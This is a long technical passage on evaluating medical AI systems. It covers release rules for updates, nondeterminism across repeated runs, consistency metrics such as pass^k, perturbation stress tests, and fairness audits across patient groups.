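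A rule that releases an update unless a test detects harm favors small tests, as does China's trigger for new submissions. Suppose the true loss on a slice is 20 points, the tolerated loss is 5, and the test is so small that its standard error is 10 points. The "no detected harm" rule releases the update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that improved 31 slices and slightly exceeded the tolerated loss on one. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test did so in 2.6%.

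If an update must pass on every slice, testing more slices does not require a stricter error level for each one. A harmful update can pass only if the test on a slice it harms is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. But acceptable updates will often fail when there are many slices. An update with a 90% chance of passing on each of 32 independent slices has only a 3% chance of passing on all of them.

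The amount of data needed is the main obstacle. If an update changes nothing on average across ten tasks and a loss of 2 points is tolerated on each, the paper's cautious formula gives about 75,000 cases per task as enough for a 90% chance of passing. An ordinary paired calculation reduces this to about 2,000 if the versions disagree on only 5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues' only tests with real data used small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test cases per digit. The rule rejected every update, including those with higher average accuracy. It also misses new errors within a slice if other cases in that slice improve.

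Labeling only the cases where the two versions disagree reduces the work. When both versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in accuracy and doesn't need a label (Balachandran, 2026, *Pay Only for Disagreement*). Suppose two versions of the X-ray classifier disagree on 300 of 10,000 images. Their accuracy on the full 10,000 can differ by at most 3 percentage points, and radiologists need to read only a sample of the 300 to estimate the difference.

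Balachandran's method, DISCERN, approves an update without any labels if the disagreement rate is clearly below the tolerated loss. With a tolerance of 1 point, it approved 56% of the harmless updates this way. For harmless updates with more disagreement, it used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labeling random cases. The language models in these tests were small Pythia models from 2023, which sorted text into categories.

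Approving an update without labels is unsafe for rare diseases if the tolerance applies only to overall accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the two versions disagree on 10 of the 1,000, the new version might miss every pneumonia case. The guarantee also doesn't cover open-ended text graded by an AI judge, where two equivalent answers rarely match word for word. For a generalist assistant, DISCERN therefore works best on outputs such as a diagnosis code or a triage level.

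### From a change plan to release decisions

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns a change plan into rules that software can apply to each new version. It first rejects any version that falls below a safety limit. It then sends a version to clinical review if performance is close to that limit or has dropped too far from a fixed reference. If the incoming patient data have shifted moderately, it approves the version on condition of closer monitoring. Otherwise, it approves the version outright. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so AEGIS can approve a new version while raising an alarm about the old one.

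The first test of AEGIS used a sepsis model built from decision trees. The safety limit was a minimum sensitivity of 65%, and a drop of more than 1.5 percentage points from the first version's 72.3% called for review.

| Version | Data | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve |
| 6 | New patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval |
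| 7 | Second hospital's patients now in the training data | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 new records with extreme, distorted values | 69.7% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean new data | 82.4% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed versions 6 to 10 to trigger particular results, so the test shows that the rules work as written, not that they would catch unexpected problems. AEGIS approved version 8 without review, even though it had lost more sensitivity than version 7. The researchers report that the same rules without the alarm would have sent it to review. They argue that trouble with the current version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That can justify a faster review, but not skipping it, since a hospital could instead switch off the current model.

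In a separate test on real differences between two hospitals, AEGIS flagged the shift in every batch of 500 patients, but in only 11% of batches of 200 and no batches of 100. It raised no false alarms. Its drift score covers only changes in the patient data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease, such as a new form of sepsis with different symptoms.

The second test, of a model that outlines brain tumors on MRI scans, bears on which earlier version a third release should be compared with. Scores measured the overlap with experts' outlines, from 0 to 1. The original reference score was 0.726, and the safety limit was 0.676. Version 7 scored 0.742 and went into use. Versions 8 to 12 scored between 0.698 and 0.723, all above the safety limit, but AEGIS rejected them because they scored below version 7.

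Requiring every version to match the last release may be too strict, because version 7's high score may partly have been luck. Some tolerance is reasonable, but its effect depends on which version it is measured from. With a tolerance of about 0.019 from the last release, AEGIS would have approved version 8, then compared version 9 with version 8, and eventually approved all five as the score fell to 0.698. A tolerance of 0.02 always measured from version 7 would have allowed version 8 but stopped version 9, which scored 0.714.

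## Repeat and perturbation experiments on reproducibility and robustness

A language model may answer the same case differently on a second run, so an apparent difference between two versions tested on the same cases may only reflect variation between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and it reports three rounds of the same evaluation with nothing changed. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5. A developer who treated the first score as the old version's and the second as the new version's would have seen a gain of almost 6 points, even though the model had not changed.

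Evaluators use two kinds of laboratory experiment to study such variation. Repeat experiments test reproducibility by running the same case many times without changing anything. Perturbation experiments test robustness by changing the input or the conditions and checking whether the system responds as it should.

### Identical wording and equivalent advice

A repeat experiment must keep the version, prompt, retrieved documents and settings fixed. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) follow the FDA and call agreement under these conditions "repeatability", and they use "reproducibility" for agreement across different conditions that the tester chose in advance, such as several prompts.

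Once evaluators know how much an unchanged assistant's answers vary between runs, they can change one component at a time. Suppose a second run of the unchanged assistant gives different treatment advice in 4 of 100 cases. After the hospital replaces a guideline in the document library, the advice differs in 10 of 100. About four of those ten differences would probably have occurred even with the old guideline.

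Evaluators also need a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. Shyr and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which runs from −1 to 1, and rescaled the average:

score = (average cosine similarity + 1) / 2

The rescaling makes answers look more alike, since a similarity of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.9. Such a measure can also miss a dangerous difference, because "start at 5 mg" and "start at 50 mg" are nearly the same text.

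Shyr and colleagues collected 912,000 answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2-1B, all released before 2025. Consistency did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. The answers from Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest model, changed least in meaning when the prompt changed. A model can therefore be consistently wrong, so a consistency score is useful only alongside an accuracy score.

For an agent that places orders, evaluators can compare the orders instead of the text. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the codes, recorded values, drugs and doses in each order, but ignored timestamps and labels. "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" therefore counted as the same order if the code matched. In one part of the experiment, counting the labels would have raised the number of tasks with differing clinical content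 from 0 to 10 out of 21.

### Why zero temperature does not guarantee identical output

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each next piece of text. At zero, it always takes the most probable piece, so the same input should give the same output, but on a shared server the output often varies.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

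A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change how the result is rounded. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word.

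Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, by sending the same request 20 times at zero temperature for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings. With no other traffic, all 20 answers were identical in every combination. With other requests running at the same time, four of the 12 combinations produced more than one answer. A model can therefore give identical answers when tested on a quiet laboratory machine but varying answers on a busy hospital server.

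Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, does not guarantee identical outputs, because the seed controls the sampling but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The type and number of chips can also change the output. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that server software has begun to adopt routines whose results do not depend on the batch size.

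Identical output across repeated runs would show only that the assistant answers one wording of a question consistently. A patient who phrases the question slightly differently might still get a different answer.

### Requiring every run to be right

A model with a 95% chance of being right on each independent run is right on all five runs only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). A model that is always right on 95 cases out of 100 and always wrong on the other five also averages 95%, but it is right on all five runs in 95% of cases. A single run per case cannot distinguish the two models, although they need different remedies. Taking the majority answer of several runs would correct most of the first model's errors but none of the second's.

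Evaluators often report a measure called pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same case are all right. If a model was right on c of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a model that was right on five of six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The similarly named pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is right, is 100% for the same model. A patient usually gets one answer and cannot tell whether it is the good one, so pass^k is the more relevant measure for medicine.

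*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 18 recent models. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, or 16 answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single runs but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

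| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four runs of one question | Right on all 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have answered only about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 runs. Its actual score was much higher because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. Repeating a question therefore revealed little about this model, much less than asking related questions did. Repetition alone lowered the score of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, by 14 points. An evaluator with 16 runs per case should use most of them on new wordings if the model already answers repeated questions consistently, and more of them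 on repeats if it does not.

The test is not medical, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. Its results on images are still a reason for caution about assistants that read scans. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped little with them. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

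### Repeated runs of clinical agents

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent had to search a patient's record, reach a decision, place orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 tool calls. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of tasks on a single run and 28% on all three runs. If it had the same 46% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 10% all three times. GPT-5.5 could evidently do some tasks reliably, but it completed many others only on some runs.

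Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the orders agents placed across repeated runs of MedAgentBench, a test that gives an agent short tasks in a simulated records system. They ran 50 tasks five times each. With Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, 20 tasks led to an order in at least one run. The orders differed between runs in 10 of them, and in four the agent placed an order on some runs but not on others. MedAgentBench graded all 10 as failures on every run, so its score did not reflect these differences.

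Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from 2024, was less stable. Its orders differed in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything, and in 28 of those they differed in a code, a recorded value, a drug or a dose. Neither model changed the content of its orders on any task it passed every time. The experiment therefore shows weak agents failing inconsistently, but it does not establish whether strong agents' orders also vary when they succeed.

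The share of tasks with at least one difference between runs can only rise as an evaluator adds runs, so a figure from five runs is not comparable with one from three. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of same-task run pairs that differ, which was 29% for Qwen3-4B.

A stronger model's overall score can be stable even when its answers to individual questions change between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of clinical questions. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the question set and on whether the model had to search for the evidence itself. Errors that appear on some questions and disappear on others cancel out in the average, so a stable score does not show that a patient's question would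 get the same answer each time.

Doctors also vary in their judgments, and in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings of preventive measures varied more than those of models such as DeepSeek-V3. The median standard deviation ranged from 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians across four scenarios, and from 0.40 to 0.55 for models. Demanding perfect agreement from a model would be unreasonable where competent doctors disagree. But a doctor can usually explain a disagreement with a colleague, whereas an assistant that reverses its advice on a second run has no new information to justify the change.

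### What to archive

A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, so outsiders who want to repeat an evaluation cannot obtain the model file. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the supplier may also replace the model without changing its name. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the replacement was open. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google withdrew it before the final evaluation and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

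An evaluator therefore has to archive everything else:

- the exact dated version of the model, and the date of each run
- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer
- the temperature, seed and reasoning effort
- the retrieved documents as they stood on that day, and every response from a tool
- all raw outputs, including refusals and failed runs
- the grading criteria, and the version and prompt of any AI judge

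GPT-6.2 Astra's strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam* was 92.4% at the highest reasoning effort and 74.3% at the lowest tested. If a report gave the model's name but omitted the reasoning effort, others could not explain this 18-point difference.

With such an archive, outsiders can regrade the saved answers and check the calculations. Bellibatlu and colleagues published 1,250 complete run records for this purpose. Outsiders can produce new answers from the same model only while the supplier keeps that version available. Models with downloadable parameters avoid this problem. Privacy can also prevent publication of the full archive, because the prompts may contain patient records that a hospital cannot publish.

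### Perturbations for a classifier and for a generalist

Most perturbations for an X-ray classifier alter the image, for instance by adding noise, and the classifier's output should stay the same. Testers can vary many more things with a generalist assistant, and its answer should sometimes change in response.

| Change | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Short of breath" becomes "can't get enough air" | Give the same advice |
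| Reordered facts | The drug list comes before the symptoms | Give the same advice |
| Irrelevant detail | The patient mentions a recent house move | Give the same advice |
| Missing image | The upload of the X-ray failed | Point out that there is no image |
| Long conversation | The patient mentioned a penicillin allergy 30 messages ago | Still take the allergy into account |
| Corrupted retrieval | A guideline in the library gives ten times the usual dose | Question the dose |

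Writing such tests takes clinical judgment. "Can't get enough air" may suggest greater distress than "short of breath", in which case more urgent advice would be correct. A clinician has to confirm that a change preserves the medical content before anyone counts a different answer as an error.

A model's response can depend on whether its own earlier answer is still in the conversation. *Same Facts, Different Updates* describes an experiment in which models divided a medical resource between two people, then saw the same scenario with one extra sentence about a patient. Three of the four models showed this effect. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss it.

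### Deriving tests from the task

Many developers of medical foundation models have published little evidence on robustness. Xian and colleagues reviewed more than 50 such models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For another 33.3%, the evidence was consistent performance on several datasets, which is weak because nobody knows how the datasets differ, and they may all come from similar hospitals. Developers tested only 9.8% of the models on data from outside sites and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

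Xian and colleagues also criticize the common practice of generating tests by searching for any small change that makes a model fail, where "small" means few altered characters or a short distance between images. This definition fits medicine badly. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character but should change the model's answer, while replacing "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen" changes most of the word but should leave the answer the same.

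Their alternative is the list of task-specific situations described earlier, which they call a robustness specification. The developer turns each item into a few measurable tests. Besides the pharmacy chatbot, they describe an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its specification covers scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image artifacts, conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images, and the position of organs relative to one another. It also covers when the assistant may refuse, for instance if image quality is too low or the image does not show human anatomy.

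To test the scanner item, for example, a developer could collect scans of similar patients from each of the four makes and require that the rate of missed findings for each make stay within a set margin of the overall rate. The developer could add to the list when a report from a hospital or patient reveals a gap.

### Medical stress tests from 2025 and 2026

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the scans and photographs from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A high score on the *JAMA* set is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to read images.

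The researchers then chose 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. The models may have memorized some of the questions or learned which diagnoses are common answers. The researchers prompted the models to reply only with an option, which discouraged them from pointing out the missing image. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% because it often refused anyway, which was the safer response but counted as wrong.

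When the answer options were reordered, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. With the image, which the model needed to answer the questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, a difference of eight questions that may be due to chance.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the models had learned to pair familiar images with answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. Counting how often a model kept its old answer would help distinguish these explanations.

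Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports six wrong answers for DeepSeek and 26 for Llama. The versions were DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, from around the start of 2025. The changed questions are harder than the originals because a model can no longer recognize the right answer and has to reject every other option.

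In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages with changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and a different tone, and found that these affected models' treatment recommendations. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians on altered cases. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in writing style or in the patient's gender altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. The comparison is valuable because some changes in style can hide or play down a symptom, which might lead a careful doctor to respond differently too.

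These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more robust on at least some tests. On the strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam*, which requires correct answers to related questions, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4%. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. An old weakness remains in a milder form, since in 8% of wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A model that makes this error could recommend the textbook treatment for a patient whose record contains an unusual reason to avoid it.

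### Contamination and saturation

Perturbations also help detect contamination, because changing a laboratory value so that a different answer becomes correct will expose a model that has memorized the question. Private cases are another safeguard. Shyr and colleagues used 90 unpublished cases of rare disease alongside 518 public exam questions, and Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. But a private test loses some of its protection once an evaluator runs it on a hosted model, because the questions pass through the supplier's servers. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

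Many medical exams are now saturated. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. Their scores ranged from 95.6% (Grok-4) to 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), a gap of about 13 questions, with no significant differences between the models.

Requiring consistency can make an easy test informative again. Each of the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve nearly every family of questions at least once, but their scores ranged from 63% to 92% when all 16 runs had to be right. A hospital choosing between two assistants with equal exam scores could repeat the exam several times with reworded questions and compare how consistently each assistant answers correctly.

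### Whether artificial perturbations predict failures in use

A common objection to these experiments is that the failures they produce are artificial. Few patients send a question with shuffled answer options, and researchers often select cases because models fail on them. Xian and colleagues similarly note that searching for small harmful changes does not guarantee examples that resemble anything a hospital would see.

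The MedAgentBench experiment shows that a laboratory setup can mislead in both directions. Some agents sent orders to an address that a real records system would reject, but the test environment reported success. In a hospital, an error message would have given the agent a chance to try again, so the test may overstate lost orders. But the main runs used a machine with no other traffic, which removed a source of variation that a hospital's server would have.

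The objection is right about error rates. A perturbation test shows that a failure can happen, but how often it happens in use depends on how often the triggering condition occurs. Suppose an assistant gives wrong advice in 2% of ordinary messages and in 10% of messages with a misspelled drug name. If 4% of messages contain such a misspelling, the overall error rate is 2.3%. In a group of patients where half the messages contain one, the rate is 6%.

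Developers can measure how often misspellings, missing attachments and contradictory facts occur in real messages by sampling conversations from a shadow deployment. They can then build the perturbations from those examples. A rare problem still deserves a test if it could cause severe harm. Finding out whether the assistants that do worst on such tests also make the most errors with patients requires comparing laboratory results with records from use for the same versions.

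## Experiments and audits on fairness between patient groups

A tester can change a patient's stated sex or race while keeping every clinical detail the same. The AI's advice should usually, but not always, stay the same. Such experiments test only one meaning of fairness. Other meanings concern error rates in real patient groups, and testing them requires confirmed diagnoses.

### Three definitions of fairness

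Let Y = 1 mean that a patient is sick, M = 1 that the system marks the patient as sick, and G the patient's group. Equal sensitivity means that the system catches the same share of sick patients in groups a and b:

P(M = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(M = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal false alarm rates. Equal calibration applies to risk scores. Among patients with the same score s, the same share must be sick in each group:

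P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Counterfactual consistency concerns a single case x. The system's answer f must be the same whichever group the case mentions:

f(x, a) = f(x, b)

If a language model's answers vary between runs, each possible answer must be equally likely for both groups.

Equal sensitivity and equal calibration can conflict when disease rates differ between patient groups. Suppose a system sorts people into a high-risk category, where 40% are sick, and a low-risk category, where 5% are sick. These percentages are the same in both patient groups, so the system is equally calibrated. It flags everyone in the high-risk category.

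| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 people, 200 sick | 100 people, 40 sick |
| Low risk | 500 people, 25 sick | 900 people, 45 sick |
| Sensitivity | 200 of 225 (89%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |

To reach 89% sensitivity in group B, the system would also have to mark about 710 of that group's low-risk people. A marked person would then have a 40% chance of disease in group A but only a 9% chance in group B. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites Chouldechova's proof that equal error rates and equal calibration cannot both hold when disease rates differ, except in special cases. A developer therefore has to choose which matters more for the intended use. Sensitivity usually matters more for a screening tool, where a missed case does the most harm, while calibration matters more for a risk estimate that a surgeon discusses with a patient.

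Counterfactual consistency is the wrong goal when group membership is clinically relevant. A young woman with abdominal pain, unlike a man, may need a pregnancy test before a CT scan. One solution is to exclude such cases. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) excluded 44 of 330 cases because the disease was much more common in one sex. The other solution is to record before the test which differences are clinically defensible, as *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does. Exclusion is simpler, but it does not test whether the model makes the distinctions it should.

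### Emergency cases with a changed identity

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a counterfactual experiment in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case came in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, and the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations in total. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also directed patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant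 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Accounts differ on the comparison behind the most striking figure. The same review states that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessment six to seven times more often than other groups, whereas Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as writing "than clinically indicated". According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the experiment compared the models' answers both with doctors' judgment and with each model's own answer when the case gave no identity. The choice of comparator can greatly change the ratio. Suppose doctors would recommend an assessment in 5% of cases, and a model recommends it for 20% of patients with no stated identity and 32% of LGBTQIA+ patients. The model's rate for LGBTQIA+ patients is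 6.4 times the doctors' rate but only 1.6 times its rate for patients with no stated identity, and only the second ratio isolates unequal treatment.

The models date from before 2025, and the cases stated each identity explicitly, which real records often do not. The main analysis also used only one answer per case, which is enough to compare group averages but not to show that the stated identity changed the advice in any particular case.

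Part of the pattern persists in OpenEvidence, a newer assistant that bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a preprint from May 2026, tested it on the same benchmark, using 100 cases and 20 labels. The assistant's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across labels. But it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about unhoused patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no identity. Mental illness is more common among unhoused people, which could justify some of this increase. The rate was 22% to 24% for transgender patients but 47% for Black transgender women, a difference that is harder to justify clinically.

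### Separating bias from noise

Many counterfactual audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the patient's identity changes. Some of those answers would also have changed if the same case had been run again with no edits. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 unchanged cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs. Their main agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, and across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

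Subtracting this noise from the flip rate does not solve the problem. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive

expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an assistant recommends an opioid in 50% of runs when the patient is a man and in 60% when the patient is a woman. Two runs for the man disagree half the time, and so do one run for the man and one for the woman. Changing the patient's sex therefore flips the recommendation no more often than random variation between runs does, even though the assistant recommends the drug 10 percentage points more often for women. A better test compares the number of flips in each direction, because random variation alone should produce about as many one way as the other.

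*EQUITRIAGE* reports both measures. Young and Matthews took 9,346 cases from a Boston emergency department's records, swapped each patient's sex and first name, and had five models assign a triage level.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Largest calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.3 points |
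| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 2.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 2.6 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 2.0 points |

The calibration gap compares how often hospitals admitted real women and real men whom the model put at the same triage level. DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of the two smallest gaps but the strongest bias against women. When the same chest pain case was presented as a woman and as a man, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. A small calibration gap therefore does not rule out unequal treatment of the same case.

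Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips went almost equally in both directions. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, the two versions of each case should have been identical, yet Nemotron's flip rate rose to 63.5%, so most of its flips are probably noise. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed, at 11.9%, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Removing the patient's identity eliminated DeepSeek's bias, but flip rates alone would not have shown this.

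### Newer models, many comparisons

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) audited 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The patient's race and sex were either stated as a label or implied only by a name. Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within one configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid.

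Every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10, which is strong evidence against bias in those ratings. The evidence against bias is weaker for opioids, because the first part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For example, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% from another.

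The audit also found two ways a test can mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two models copied it every time, so the test could not detect bias in their ratings. In the main test, the model gemma3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If that had been the only name used for White men, an effect of the name would have looked like an effect of race.

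Horiuchi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are biased. They had the models diagnose 286 published radiology cases with the patient's race and sex varied. Accuracy differed significantly in 10 of 216 comparisons by race and 4 of 72 by sex, but the study did not correct for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 and 4 such results. Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, because no significant differences appeared with that prompt. In *EQUITRIAGE*, however, the same kind of prompt raised the flip rate in four of five models and reduced agreement with human triage in all five. A hospital should therefore test such a prompt on its own task before relying on it.

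Changing the patient's identity in a question cannot reveal every kind of bias. If a question assumes that Black patients feel less pain, a model that accepts the premise gives a biased answer, even though there is no second version to compare it with. For *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) wrote sets of questions to provoke biased answers, which raters from different backgrounds then judged. Their results concern earlier models, but the method can still find biases that identity changes miss. Like perturbation tests, it can't measure how often a failure occurs in use.

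### Real images and small groups

Audits of real images can measure sensitivity in actual patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two older chest X-ray models, mainly CheXzero, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the largest dataset, CheXzero more often declared sick patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and this error was even more common for Black women. On 666 images that radiologists had also read, CheXzero's overall accuracy was similar to or better than theirs, but its gaps between groups were larger.

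The size of individual gaps is less certain. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison with radiologists. These are implausible for 666 images and may come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent data. On a Spanish dataset, the gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 was 100 percentage points for detecting a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 images showed such a tube, and only some of those came from these two age groups.

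The number of sick patients needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 sick patients per group. If 5% of people have the disease, the developer has to test about 2,800 people from each group to find that many. Measuring the gap in sensitivity between two groups to within 5 points takes twice as many sick patients, about 277 in each group. Fibresolve's whole cohort included only 83 patients with its target disease, so its subgroup results could only be exploratory.

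For a classifier with one task and eight patient groups, the developer needs eight such estimates. For a generalist assistant with 50 tasks, the developer needs 400, which require about 55,600 sick patients. About 22,000 people would be enough if each had a confirmed answer for all 50 conditions, but the total would be 1.1 million if every task used different people. Running each case several times reduces the noise in the model's answers but doesn't increase the number of patients in the sample.

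Pooling tasks is one way to manage with less data. Ten tasks with 14 sick patients each provide 140 together. But a pooled sensitivity of 90% can result from 95% on nine tasks and 45% on the tenth. A compromise is to keep the groups separate but use a statistical model to pull each small group's result toward the average. If the system catches 12 of 20 patients in a group (60%) and the overall sensitivity is 90%, the model might estimate 75% for that group. This adjustment is sensible if the low result was due to chance, but if the failure is real, it hides part of it.

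A developer could also prioritize tasks by potential harm, fully testing five, such as recognizing heart attacks and calculating doses, and roughly checking the other 45. The full tests would then require 40 estimates instead of 400. But in the OpenEvidence audit, a developer who had examined only triage, tests and treatment would have missed the large differences in mental health screening.

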